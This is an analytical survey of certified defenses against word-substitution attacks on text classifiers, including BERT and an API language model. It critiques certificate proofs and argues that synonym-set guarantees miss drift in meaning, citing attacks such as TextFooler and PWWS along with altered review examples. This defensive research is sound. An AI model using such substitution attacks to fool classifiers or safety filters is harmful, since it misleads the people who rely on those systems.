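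When it appeared, SAFER had the highest certified accuracy on both datasets it was tested on. On IMDB it reached 81.16% with the convolutional network and 87.35% with BERT, compared with 79.74% for the better of two IBP methods. On Amazon product reviews, which have five labels, it reached 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for IBP. Unprotected BERT scored 91% on unaltered IMDB reviews but only 20.1% under the TextFooler attack. SAFER was the first method to give BERT a useful certified accuracy on this task.

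These figures depend strongly on the synonym lists, so a method's certified accuracy with one set of lists doesn't predict its accuracy with another. When Zhao and colleagues reran SAFER with BERT, they used the lists of Jia and colleagues, which they describe as more complicated, and required 99.9% confidence instead of 99%. Certified accuracy on IMDB was 69.20%, about 18 percentage points lower than the original result with BERT.

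### Hiding and deleting words

SAFER requires the defender to know the attacker's lists, because the overlaps depend on them. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, call that assumption unrealistic and remove it. Their method, RanMASK, makes each random copy by replacing a fixed share of the words with a blank marker. If every word the attacker changed is hidden, the copy is identical to the one the original sentence would produce with the same positions hidden, whatever the new words are. The certificate therefore depends only on the number of changed words.

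For a text of *h* words in which *k* stay visible, the chance that a copy shows at least one of *d* changed words is

Δ = 1 − C(*h* − *d*, *k*) / C(*h*, *k*)

where C(*h*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *h*. Take a news item of 40 words and hide 90% of them, so that four stay visible. With five changed words, Δ = 0.427.

The correct label's share of the vote can fall by at most βΔ, where β is the share of correct answers among the copies that show a changed position. Zeng and colleagues estimated β by choosing positions at random and found it almost equal to the overall share of correct answers, so they use the overall share instead. Certifying the news item then requires the correct label to get 87.3% of the vote for five changes and 98.5% for six, and the item can't be certified for seven.

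However, an attacker doesn't choose positions at random. The classifier is most likely to label a copy correctly when the copy shows the most informative words, so β can be higher at the positions an attacker would target. The safe choice is β = 1, which raises the requirement for five changes to 92.7%. RanMASK's published radii (the numbers of changes it certifies) are therefore somewhat optimistic as guarantees.

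With that approximation, RanMASK certified more than half of AG News texts against changes to any five words, while labeling 91.1% of unaltered texts correctly. On SST-2, the two-label version of SST, it certified more than half of the sentences against changes to any two words. This required hiding at least 70% of the words, which lowered accuracy from a best of 92.4% to 83.3%. When it hid 90%, the classifier did no better than chance, because few copies still showed the words that expressed the sentiment.

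Without the lists, the guarantee also covers replacements that reverse the meaning. In a later journal version, *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) add a condition that altered texts must stay close in meaning, and write that people should judge whether a change alters the meaning. But the formula for Δ doesn't include this condition, so it doesn't affect the calculation.

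The 2021 paper also shows that accuracy under attack can be misleading for a voting classifier. On AG News, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 78.6% when the attacker saw only vote shares, but 26.1% when the system averaged the base classifier's scores instead of counting votes. Zeng and colleagues explain that SAFER's votes are often nearly unanimous, so a single substitution produces no visible change and the attacker can't tell which substitutions are promising. The certificate applies to the vote and doesn't depend on this effect.

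A single inserted word puts a text outside the guarantees of both SAFER and RanMASK, because every later word moves to a new position. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) deletes words at random instead of hiding them. Its certificate covers every text within a certain edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

If each word is deleted with probability *p*, a copy loses all *r* substituted words with probability *p*<sup>r</sup>. CERT-ED certifies *r* edits when the gap between the top two labels is at least 2(1 − *p*<sup>r</sup>). SAFER's test has the same form but uses each word's overlap in place of the deletion rate, so the limits in the earlier table apply here too. A deletion rate of 90% allows at most six edits, and 95% allows at most 13.

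CERT-ED reports a median certified distance of six at a 90% deletion rate, the highest possible at that rate, on datasets of spam emails and unreliable news. On IMDB the median was two, although the reviews are about as long as the emails. In CERT-ED's run of RanMASK on AG News, the median was two words at the highlighted setting, compared with the five that Zeng and colleagues reported for heavier masking. CERT-ED acknowledges that a few edits can change a text's meaning, particularly in sentiment analysis.

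Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words before a classifier fails. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the deletion rate depend on the text's length, which increased the median number of texts that a certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This makes the proof harder. Inserting or deleting a word changes the text's length and thus its deletion rate, so the original and altered texts can produce the same copy with different probabilities. SAFER avoids this problem by using equal noise sets, and AdaptDel handles it with a more general bound.

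### Adding noise to vectors

Zhao and colleagues' own method, CISS, uses a small convolutional network to turn the whole text into a vector. It then adds random numbers from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to that vector, and BERT classifies the result. CISS repeats this many times to get the vote. Because it has no noise sets, it doesn't need connected components.

To cover the product set, CISS uses IBP on the small network and computes the greatest distance, *D*, that any allowed combination of synonyms could move the vector. It certifies the text if

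σ Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) ≥ *D*

where *p* is a lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote, σ is the spread of the noise, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 1, a distance of 1 requires 84.1% of the vote and a distance of 2 requires 97.7%. IBP only has to pass through the small network, so its bounds don't have time to become very loose.

With the lists of Jia and colleagues, CISS reached a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp, compared with 69.20% and 80.63% for SAFER.

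Ye, Yin and colleagues, in *UniT*, remove IBP from this approach. They add the noise directly to BERT's word vectors, whose distances they can calculate exactly. If *d*<sub>i</sub> is the distance from word *i* to its farthest synonym, the greatest distance for the whole text is

*D* = √(*d*<sub>1</sub>² + *d*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *d*<sub>L</sub>²)

Changing four words by a distance of 0.5 each moves the text's vector a total distance of 1, and changing sixteen words by the same amount moves it 2. Quadrupling the number of changes only doubles the total distance because each word moves the vector along its own coordinates.

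The same paper examined how CISS balances accuracy and certification on Yelp. CISS trains with a penalty that grows with *D*. When the researchers replaced *D* with a lower estimate, accuracy on unaltered text rose from 93.88% to 96.34%, but CISS could certify only 0.81% of predictions. With a higher estimate, accuracy fell to 89.57% and CISS certified 99.56%. The higher estimate also gave slightly better certified accuracy than the original *D*, 89.18% compared with 88.60%. The researchers attribute this to the looseness of IBP, which they say keeps CISS from finding a good balance.

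Delattre and colleagues combine word noise with Gaussian noise to certify a safety filter for text and images together. Their motivating example is a text and an image that are each harmless alone but unsafe as a pair. They prove that separate certificates for text changes and image changes can't simply be combined to cover both, because both kinds of change reduce the same margin in the vote. The joint certificate must be computed for the worst combination of the two. A smoothing certificate can thus account for the combined effect of several changes on the prediction, but it doesn't measure their combined effect on meaning.

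### A guarantee borrowed from privacy

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) builds on differential privacy, a theory about releasing statistics from a database without exposing any single record. Its method, WordDP, treats the sentence as the database and each word as a record. It samples altered sentences and averages the classifier's scores for them, giving more weight to sentences whose scores are close to the original's.

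WordDP uses differential privacy, which limits the ratio between scores instead of their difference. If the method satisfies the definition with privacy parameter ε, no label's expected score can change by more than a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup> between any two sentences in the perturbation set. The top score could fall by that factor while the runner-up rises by it, so WordDP certifies a text when the top score is more than *e*<sup>2ε</sup> times the runner-up. With two labels, the top label needs more than 73.1% of the total score at ε = 0.5 and more than 95.3% at ε = 1.5. At ε = 1.5, WordDP certified almost nothing on IMDB.

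One value of ε covers the whole set of sentences with up to *R* changes, so the permitted loss doesn't grow with each word as it does in SAFER. On AG News, a larger *R* usually raised certified accuracy, because it added more varied sentences to the average.

The proof has a gap when *R* is smaller than the number of replaceable words. It assumes that samples for the original and altered sentences come from the same set. But if an attacker has already changed *R* words, sampling up to *R* further changes can produce sentences that differ from the original in 2*R* words. These sentences have positive probability when sampling from the altered sentence but zero probability when sampling from the original, so no finite factor can relate the two probabilities.

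The experiments also give reason for caution. Wang and colleagues checked how often WordDP correctly classified attacked texts whose originals it had certified. The best result was 97.2% on IMDB but only 71.9% on AG News, although they reported accuracy close to 100% on unaltered texts. If the certificates had been valid and covered those attacks, WordDP would have made very few of these errors. The attack took its replacements from WordNet and also swapped names, so some of its texts may have been outside the certified sets.

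WordDP assumes that all the words on a synonym list have the same list. If "cheap" is a synonym of both "inexpensive" and "shoddy", then "inexpensive" and "shoddy" must be synonyms too. Under this assumption, a word's synonym set is its entire connected component, so one substitution can reach any word that a chain of substitutions could. Anchoring the set to the original sentence therefore doesn't change which words are within reach.

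### Smoothing a language model

CluCERT, the December 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, applies randomized smoothing to large language models that are available only through a paid interface. It works in four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the method keeps only a fixed number of them.
2. The method masks some of the remaining words at random and fills the gaps with similar words, mostly from WordNet.
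3. A program groups the resulting copies by meaning and discards all but the largest group.
4. The language model labels the copies in that group, and the majority label wins.

The test is similar to RanMASK's. The margin between the top two labels must exceed 2γΔ, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, represents how stable the predictions are after the gaps are filled. A smaller γ makes certification easier.

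With ChatGPT-3.5, CluCERT certified robustness to an average of 1.58 changed words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for RanMASK on the same shortened texts. On GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, CluCERT certified robustness to an average of 1.16 changed words, including changes to the numbers that determine the answer.

Several steps weaken these figures as guarantees. The radius applies to the shortened text, but a changed word in the full text could alter which words the language model keeps. The proof also assumes that the original and altered texts produce the same copy whenever the method masks all the changed words. But filling a gap from WordNet requires looking up the masked word, so a changed word can still affect the copy. RanMASK avoids this problem by leaving the gaps blank.

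According to the theorem about grouping copies by meaning, the certified radius grows if grouping raises the correct label's share and lowers the other labels' shares, but the theorem doesn't prove that grouping has this effect. In the experiments, grouping increased the average radius from 1.51 to 1.58 on SST-2 and from 3.38 to 3.51 on AG News. The filter removes random copies from the vote if their meaning has drifted, but it doesn't restrict the attacker's choice of words.

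## What anchoring limits and what it leaves open

IBP and randomized smoothing prove that a prediction stays constant over an anchored set, but neither checks whether the sentences in the set keep their meaning. Jia and colleagues compare their attacker, who can change every word a little, to one who changes every pixel of an image a little. The image usually looks the same to a viewer, but a text changed this way may not keep its meaning, so anchoring alone is not enough to prevent meaning drift.

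### Three premises and the limits they imply

Let *d*(*v*, *w*) be the difference in meaning between two words, and *D*(*x*, *x̃*) the difference between two sentences. The case for anchoring then needs three premises:

1. Closeness: each allowed word lies within a tolerance τ of the original word, so *d*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x̃*<sub>i</sub>) ≤ τ.
2. Addition: a sentence changes by no more than the sum of its word changes, so *D*(*x*, *x̃*) ≤ *d*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x̃*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *d*(*x*<sub>L</sub>, *x̃*<sub>L</sub>).
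3. Label: a sentence keeps its label as long as its total change stays below some margin *m*.

If a chain replaces one word *k* times, and each new word is within τ of the one before, the last word is at most *k*τ from the first by the triangle inequality. An anchored set allows at most one replacement per word, so the total drift in a sentence with *R* changed words is at most *R*τ.

Both results are cases of a single formula. If the word at position *i* makes *h*<sub>i</sub> hops, then

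*D*(*x*, *x̃*) ≤ τ(*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *h*<sub>L</sub>)

Only the total number of hops matters here, and it makes no difference how they are spread over the sentence. With τ = 0.5, the distance limit that most of the word lists use, the formula gives:

| Change | Limit | Value | In the anchored set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word, one hop | τ | 0.5 | Yes |
| One word, four hops | 4τ | 2.0 | No |
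| Four words, one hop each | 4τ | 2.0 | Yes |
| All nine words of an SNLI hypothesis, one hop each | 9τ | 4.5 | Yes |
| 33 words of a film review, one hop each | 33τ | 16.5 | Yes |

Anchoring therefore stops changes from accumulating at one position but not across positions. When *R* = *L*, the limit grows with the length of the text. Five anchored replacements have a limit of 2.5, while a chain of any length can move a single word by at most 2, the greatest possible distance between two vectors of length one.

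These limits are upper bounds, so a sentence may move less than they allow. Counter-fitting aims to put antonyms such as "good" and "bad" at right angles, a distance of about 1.41. Three anchored replacements have a slightly higher limit of 1.5, but replacing three neutral nouns with near-synonyms changes a review's meaning less than replacing "good" with "bad". The formula therefore shows that anchoring does not guarantee a small change. Whether the change is large in practice depends on which words move and in which direction.

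### Words that are too far away at the first hop

The closeness premise fails for some of the words on the lists. Jia and colleagues print 30 randomly chosen successful attacks, ten for each of three networks, all from inside the anchored set. One review describes a film as "shot on a small budget", and the altered version has "murdered on a tiny budget". "Shot" and "murdered" are close in one sense of "shot", but a word has only one counter-fitted vector for all its senses. The language-model filter was meant to remove words that don't fit their context, but it did not remove this one. In the same review, a play's "ancient curse" becomes a toy's "old curse".

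The same kind of error can recur. "Toughest" replaces "worst" in three of the ten reviews printed for the normally trained network. In one of them, "the worst excuse for a motion picture" becomes "the toughest excuse for a motion picture", which hardly means anything.

Even a good list of substitutes contains words that differ in ways a single distance can't capture. Edmonds's doctoral thesis on choosing between near-synonyms by computer separates differences in what the words refer to, what they imply, what attitude they express and what style they belong to. Near-synonyms can also differ in which other words they go with. "Cheap" and "inexpensive" both mean low-priced but express different attitudes. For sentiment classification, attitude matters most, so τ would have to be measured mainly on that scale, but the distance between word vectors combines all these differences.

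Some substitutions change a sentence's meaning on their own. Anchoring doesn't cause this error, since the first hop of a chain would allow the same substitution. Fixing it requires a better substitution list, even for a certificate that allows only one substitution.

### Adding up the changes or averaging them

The best reply to the *R*τ limit is that meaning depends on the average change per word. If every word in an anchored set stays within τ of the original word, the average does too, regardless of the text's length. With chained substitution, the average could reach *k*τ after *k* hops at every position.

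The average has some appeal as a measure of tone because a reader of a long review forms an overall impression from many words, and slightly altering a few doesn't change it much. Jia and colleagues' simplest network for film reviews averages the word vectors, while the one for SNLI adds them. These designs aren't evidence of how people read, but they suit the tasks, since the verdict is repeated in a review and each point usually appears only once in a nine-word hypothesis.

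But the average change per word doesn't separate anchored sets from chains as well as the reply needs. In the earlier example, three hops turned "The hotel was inexpensive" into "The hotel was awful". Three hops averaged over four words come to at most 0.375, which is below τ, so a rule that limited only the average would allow the sentence that anchoring is meant to exclude. Anchoring instead limits the largest change to any one word, as in the comparison with pixels. This rules out "awful" here but doesn't limit the number of smaller changes.

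For texts that make many separate claims, adding up the changes in meaning is a better guide than averaging them over the words. A recipe or a contract has changed if any one of its instructions has changed. If each replacement independently has a 2% chance of altering a claim that matters, a text with 33 replacements has a 49% chance of at least one altered claim (1 − 0.98<sup>33</sup>). A reader could then follow a wrong instruction even though the average change per word is tiny.

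### Changes in the same direction

When an attacker chooses the words, there is no reason to expect small changes to cancel out. Averages are reassuring mainly because people expect them to, as when one replacement makes a review slightly warmer, the next makes it slightly colder, and the tone stays about the same.

Think of each replacement as a shift of length 0.5 in some direction. Ten shifts in the same direction add up to 5.0. Ten shifts in independent random directions mostly cancel, and their combined length is typically about √10 × 0.5, or 1.6. The gap widens as the number of changes grows:

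| Words replaced | Total, same direction | Total, random directions | Average shift, same direction | Average shift, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 33 | 16.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

When the changes are random, the average shift shrinks as more words change, so a long text is safer than a short one. But the average shift stays at the full 0.5 if the changes are aligned, however long the text is.

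An attacker aims to change the classifier's answer, not the meaning, but to the extent that the classifier's score tracks sentiment, words that push the score toward "negative" will tend to sound more negative. One of the printed attacks alters an enthusiastic review of a horror film, full of words for fear and gloom, and nearly all the replacements move from "frightening" toward "bad". A "genuinely frightening portrayal" becomes an "honestly terrible description", a "truly creepy" actor becomes "truly horrible", the "downbeat" ending becomes "dismal", and a "moody, spooky score" becomes a "lunatic, terrible score".

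A certificate has to cover such sentences whether or not anyone would write them. A random sample can also easily miss them. If each of ten replacements is equally likely to make a text warmer or colder, only one combination in 1,024 makes it colder at all ten positions. This may partly explain why training on randomly altered reviews helped so little against the attack. Jia and colleagues added four random versions of each review, which would almost never include one where all the changes point the same way.

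### When replacements affect each other

The argument so far has assumed that the changes in meaning from individual replacements add up, and the problem has been how large the sum can get. That assumption is also doubtful, because replacements can interact, as they did in the earlier comparison between a sequel and its original. If "chilly" is on the lists for both "cool" and "cold", then "The water was cool, not cold" can become "The water was chilly, not chilly", although either replacement alone gives a sensible sentence. Each replacement changes its word's meaning only slightly, but adding the two changes doesn't capture the shift from a plain statement to a contradiction.

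Philosophers of language have studied a stricter version of the question, in which the words are exact synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) distinguishes two principles: that replacing one expression with a synonym preserves the meaning of the whole, and that replacing several at once does too. The logician Wilfrid Hodges proved that the two are equivalent if synonyms can always replace each other without producing nonsense. English doesn't quite meet that condition, since "probable" can't replace "likely" in "Jacques is likely to leave."

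With exact synonyms, the single-replacement principle implies that replacing several words also preserves a sentence's meaning. The words can be changed one at a time, and because "means the same as" is transitive, the last sentence means the same as the first. The argument fails for near-synonyms because "means nearly the same as" is not transitive. A sentence with *R* anchored replacements is the end of a series of *R* + 1 sentences, each differing from the previous one by one replacement. Anchoring prevents chains of substitutions for a single word, but small changes in meaning can still accumulate across this series of sentences.

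Berto and Hornischer (2023), in *Cognitive synonymy*, call such a series a "dead parrot" series, after the Monty Python sketch in which a customer says in one phrase after another that his parrot has died. A speaker may accept every neighboring pair as equivalent and still hesitate to call the first and last phrases equivalent. Berto and Hornischer also give an example from algebra, where each line of a calculation follows trivially from the one before, but the last line is far from obvious given the first.

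They also discuss a theorem by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, which bears directly on the free combination of replacements. Write A ≈ B if two sentences are similar in meaning, and suppose the following:

- Every sentence is similar to itself, and similarity works in both directions.
- A chain of similar sentences, perhaps a long one, connects any two sentences.
- A logical truth is never similar to a contradiction.
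- "Not", "and" and "or" can combine any sentences into new ones.
- Replacing the parts of such a combination with similar parts gives a similar whole.

Leitgeb proved that these assumptions contradict one another. The proof takes a chain from a logical truth to a contradiction and keeps shortening it until the two are neighbors. One way to shorten it uses the sentence "an odd number of A, B and C are true", written F(A, B, C), which can be built from "not", "and" and "or". F(A, B, B) is true exactly when A is true, because the two Bs cancel, and F(B, B, C) is true exactly when C is true for the same reason. Suppose A ≈ B and B ≈ C. Replacing A with B in the first place and B with C in the third turns F(A, B, B) into F(B, B, C). By the last assumption, these two compounds are similar, even though the first is equivalent to A and the second to C, which is two links from A in the chain.

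Every replacement in that step is anchored. Each part changes at most once, and only to a direct neighbor, but the whole sentence still moves two hops. If chains of similar sentences lead from truths to contradictions, the theorem refutes the simple idea that similar parts always make a similar whole. More careful substitution lists wouldn't make that idea true, because the proof never uses a bad replacement. The theorem doesn't refute the addition premise, which allows a total of 2τ for two replacements. The compound sentence is also artificial, and nobody writes film reviews in that form. The theorem shows that combining replacements freely must fail somewhere, but not how often.

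Repeated words are a more common problem. Replacing the second name in "Cicero is Cicero" with "Tully" turns a trivial sentence into an informative one, although both names refer to the same Roman orator. Some philosophers, including Kit Fine, regard the two names as synonyms and attribute the difference to the repetition. On this view, part of a sentence's meaning depends on its words taken together, and separate substitution lists for each word can't capture it.

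One printed attack disturbs a repetition in this way. A reviewer of the television series *Full House* distinguishes good "cliched writing" from bad and then says the series is the bad kind. The attack changed "cliched" to "corny" in the first two places but not the third, so the series no longer belongs to either kind the reviewer has just introduced. Changing all three would have kept the connection. In another review, the attack replaced "moods" with "passions" both times, and the second mention still refers back to the first, even though "passions" is the wrong word. A text with more replacements can therefore be closer to the original than one with fewer, and neither a sum nor a count of changes would reflect that.

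A single substitution can break a fixed phrase. The linguist Ray Jackendoff estimated that English has about 25,000 idioms, such as "kick the bucket", whose meaning doesn't obviously follow from their words. In the printed attacks, "good will" becomes "good willpower" and "catch phrases" becomes "captures phrases". A substitution can also make a quotation wrong, even when the two words are close synonyms. The *Full House* reviewer quotes the line "you got it dude", which the attack changes to "you got it bro".

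### Sorting the printed attacks

Anchoring addresses only the damage to meaning that accumulates over several replacements, so its usefulness depends on how much of the damage in these attacks is of that kind. A simple test for a given replacement is to undo all the others and see whether the damage remains. If it does, the replacement is a single-word error.

| Original | Altered | With only one replacement | Verdict |
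|---|---|---|---|
| "shot on a small budget" | "murdered on a tiny budget" | "Murdered" is already wrong | Single-word error |
| "the worst excuse" | "the toughest excuse" | Already wrong | Single-word error |
| "rarely funny" | "rarely hilarious" | Already a milder complaint | Single-word error |
| "a stiff turns up" (a corpse) | "a rigid turns up" | Already wrong | Single-word error |
| "bad cliched writing", assigned to the series | "Corny" in two of three places | One change can break the link | Single-word error |
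| "amazingly awful" | "marvellously horrifying" | Still criticism, or at least doubtful | Accumulation |
| Praise for a horror film | Seven or so words moved from "frightening" toward "bad" | Some phrases wrong, verdict intact | Both |

"Rarely hilarious" is an unusual case because the problem doesn't come from a bad entry in the substitution list. "Hilarious" is stronger than "funny", but a show that is rarely hilarious may still be funny most of the time, so the stronger word weakens the criticism when it follows "rarely". Whether two replacements shift a sentence's meaning in the same direction therefore depends on the rest of the sentence as well as the lists.

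The clearest case of accumulation is "marvellously horrifying", which replaces both words of "amazingly awful" in a complaint about a low-budget monster film. "Marvellously awful" would still be a complaint, but "amazingly horrifying" is harder to judge because a monster film is supposed to horrify. With both changes, the phrase reads like a recommendation.

By this test, single-word errors are much more common in the printed attacks than accumulation. Better substitution lists would probably fix more of these errors than any change to the rule for combining words. But the sample underrepresents accumulation, because the attack stops as soon as the classifier gives the wrong answer, even if more words could be replaced. The perturbation set also includes texts in which every replaceable word is different, and the certificate covers those too.

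### If only the label has to survive

A defender of anchored sets can concede this drift and still argue that, for a sentiment classifier, substitutions only have to preserve the label, which is what Jia and colleagues aim for. Many changes of meaning don't affect the label. If "murdered on a tiny budget" appears in a review that otherwise praises the film, the review is still positive. Another of their reviews ends with a score of "4/10", which the attack left in place, and readers wouldn't take that for a recommendation whichever adjectives were changed. The altered review of the horror film still mentions "uniformly fine acting" and a "gripping narrative", and ends by calling the film "a real sleeper".

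This defence reduces the sum considerably, since only words that express a judgment can move the label. But those are the words that an attacker has most reason to change, and all in the same direction. Suppose a review has *n* judgment words, each worth +0.4 on a scale of tone, and readers call it positive if the total is above zero. Suppose also that every one of those words has a replacement that lowers its value by 0.5. After *R* changes the total is 0.4*n* − 0.5*R*:

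| Judgment words | Unchanged | One change | Three changes | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | −2.0 |

In all three reviews, replacing any one word keeps the label, but replacing all of them reverses it. The longest review is no safer than the shortest, because the average value per word falls from 0.4 to −0.1 in each. If the original words were stronger, at +0.9 each, replacing all of them would leave an average of +0.4 and the label would stay the same. Under these assumptions, an anchored set without a budget is safe only for texts whose judgment words are on average further than τ from neutral.

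Some evidence suggests that the problem cases are texts near the boundary. When the attack fooled Jia and colleagues' certifiably trained network, the network's confidence in the correct label had usually been low before any words were changed. It had exceeded 70% for only 14% of those reviews, compared with 92% for the normally trained network. In the ten attacks printed for the certifiably trained network, its confidence in the original review ranged from 50.1% to 72.5%. Several of these reviews are mixed, such as one that calls a film bad but praises its sets and last shot. A network's confidence isn't the same as a reader's, but mixed reviews are probably close to the boundary for readers too.

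The requirement for a certificate partly helps the defence. A classifier's score must stay on the correct side of the decision threshold for every combination of substitutions, and strongly worded texts are more likely to meet that condition. The certified texts may therefore be the ones whose true label is least likely to change. This assumes that the classifier's score reflects the strength of the wording. If training has taught the classifier to ignore differences between listed words, a mild review could be certified as easily as a strong one.

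The defence is much weaker for tasks where the label depends on an exact claim. An SNLI premise that describes "a small dog" entails the hypothesis "The dog is small" but not "The dog is tiny". Replacing "small" with "tiny" in the hypothesis therefore changes the correct label in a single hop, though the same substitution did no harm in the review about the film's budget.

### Keeping the number of changes small

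A small count budget is the most direct way to limit the drift that accumulates across positions. Total drift is at most τ when *R* = 1 and 3τ when *R* = 3, whatever the text's length, so the budget helps most with long texts. In the example above, three changes reversed the meaning of the review with three judgment words but barely affected the review with twenty.

A budget of only two changes (*R* = 2) still allows substitutions to interact, as in "The water was chilly, not chilly." Any budget above zero allows single-word errors.

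A budget would have little downside, since it only removes sentences that the certificate would otherwise have to cover. Few researchers use one, perhaps because it barely raises the certified accuracy of a network already trained for certification. But with a budget, researchers could more easily defend the claim that the sentences in a set keep the original meaning than they can with the uncapped sets that Ye and colleagues mainly test and Bouri and colleagues still use.

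Limiting the total distance instead of the number of changes would make three long hops count for more than three short ones. It would still allow the contradiction about the water, because both of its hops are short.

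## What human and lexical studies show about substituted sentences

The limit *R*τ caps how far an anchored sentence could drift, but it does not measure how much meaning altered sentences lose in practice. Researchers have studied this loss by checking single replacements against a dictionary and by asking people to judge single replacements or rate whole texts. Most of the evidence concerns single-word errors, and very little tracks how the loss grows as more words change.

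### Replacements checked against a dictionary

WordNet lists a word's synonyms separately for each of its senses. Chiang and Lee give the example of a review that says "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym of "recommend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, and "urge" and "advocate" in the sense of pushing for something. PWWS, an attack that takes its replacements from WordNet, pools the lists for all senses, so it could produce "I highly urge it".

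Chiang and Lee examined how often substituted words keep the original word's sense, using 4,140 AG News items that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. They used a program to identify the sense of each original word, then classified the 26,600 replacements. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the sense the text used, while 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense. About 3.8% were other forms of the same word. The 20.2% figure is approximate, because the paper's appendix lists 16.2% for the same number of words.

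Most certified methods build their lists from counter-fitted vectors instead. For the words that another attack, TextFooler, had changed in AG News, Chiang and Lee looked up the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbors and sorted those too:

| Type of neighbor | Average number out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the sense used | 0.22 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 |
| Other form of the same word | 1.55 |
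| Antonym | 0 |
| None of these | 27.22 |

The neighbors of "team" in a headline about a private space launch included "squad" and "group", but also "machine", "equipment" and "computers". The replacements TextFooler chose were no better than the neighbor lists. Of the 49,510 replacements it made against BERT, 0.8% were synonyms in the right sense and 91% fell into the last category.

Jia and colleagues allow at most eight neighbors, not 30. The nearest eight should be better than the rest, but they are a subset of the nearest 30, so they can't contain more than 0.22 matching synonyms on average for the same words and vectors. That is at most 3% of a full list of eight.

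However, WordNet is a strict standard. It lists only one matching synonym for "recommend" in the review, so even a perfect list of 30 words could contain only one match. "Endorse" would not count, though many readers would accept it in that sentence. Chiang and Lee treat a WordNet synonym as the minimum for a valid replacement, but they did not ask people to judge the 27 neighbors in the last category. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that minimum, because users in its survey preferred replacements that a program had chosen to fit the context over the benchmark's reference answers. The dictionary counts therefore show that these lists contain few true synonyms, but they overstate how many replacements would spoil a sentence, and they are weak evidence of how many would change a topic or sentiment label.

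### What the similarity filters let through

Many attacks discard a replacement if its vector is too far from the original word's. Chiang and Lee tested how well this separates synonyms in the right sense from worse replacements, using a score on which 1 is perfect and, by their account, 0.5 is guesswork:

| Replacements to be filtered out | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.98 |
| Random rare words | 0.92 |
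| Random common words | 0.90 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.63 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.43 |

The last score is below 0.5 because other forms of a word tend to lie closer to it than its synonyms do. A stricter threshold therefore favors replacements such as "voted" for "vote", which keep most of the meaning but break the grammar. An automatic grammar checker missed most of these errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form, the checker reported 0.97 errors.

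They also tested the sentence encoders that attacks use to compare whole passages. They replaced one to ten words in a news item and measured its similarity to the original after each step. Replacing words with random common words left the average similarity above roughly 0.80, and attacks often set their similarity threshold at 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. The experiment varies the number of replacements, but it measures an encoder's score, which barely reflects whether the meaning is preserved.

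A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that an altered text keeps its original meaning. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) relies on the similarity score BERTScore to call most of the changes it tests "semantically faithful". TextFooler's altered texts scored 0.99, but TextFooler had changed only about 8% of the text, so most of the compared text was identical.

### Single replacements judged by readers

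Morris and colleagues showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they set the minimum acceptable cosine similarity at 0.9. The distance limit for Jia and colleagues' word lists is looser, allowing a cosine similarity as low as 0.875, or 0.75 as Morris and colleagues interpret it.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports human ratings of word replacements made by four attacks on AG News and short Yelp reviews. For each attack, crowdworkers judged 100 word pairs alone and another 100 inside an 11-word stretch of text. They rated their agreement that the change preserves the meaning on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

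| Attack | Source of replacements | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's guesses for the position | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT's guesses for the position | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS loses more than a point when raters see the context, which fits Chiang and Lee's finding that most of its replacements belong to the wrong sense. TextFooler draws its replacements from the same kind of vectors as most certified lists but uses a looser similarity threshold, so the share of acceptable words on Jia and colleagues' lists is probably higher than 24%. Hauser and colleagues found that people accept a replacement more often when its vector is closer to the original word's. This is consistent with Chiang and Lee's finding,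 because vector distance can screen out unrelated words and still fail to separate one sense from another.

### From single words to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues concluded that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. They calculated this range without having anyone rate the whole texts. They counted an attack as valid only if every replacement in it was valid, and assumed that replacements succeed or fail independently. If a share *p* of an attack's replacements is valid, a text with *i* replacements is valid with probability *p*<sup>i</sup>. With *p* = 0.24, that is 24% for one replacement, 5.8% for two and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed gave about 4% for TextFooler.

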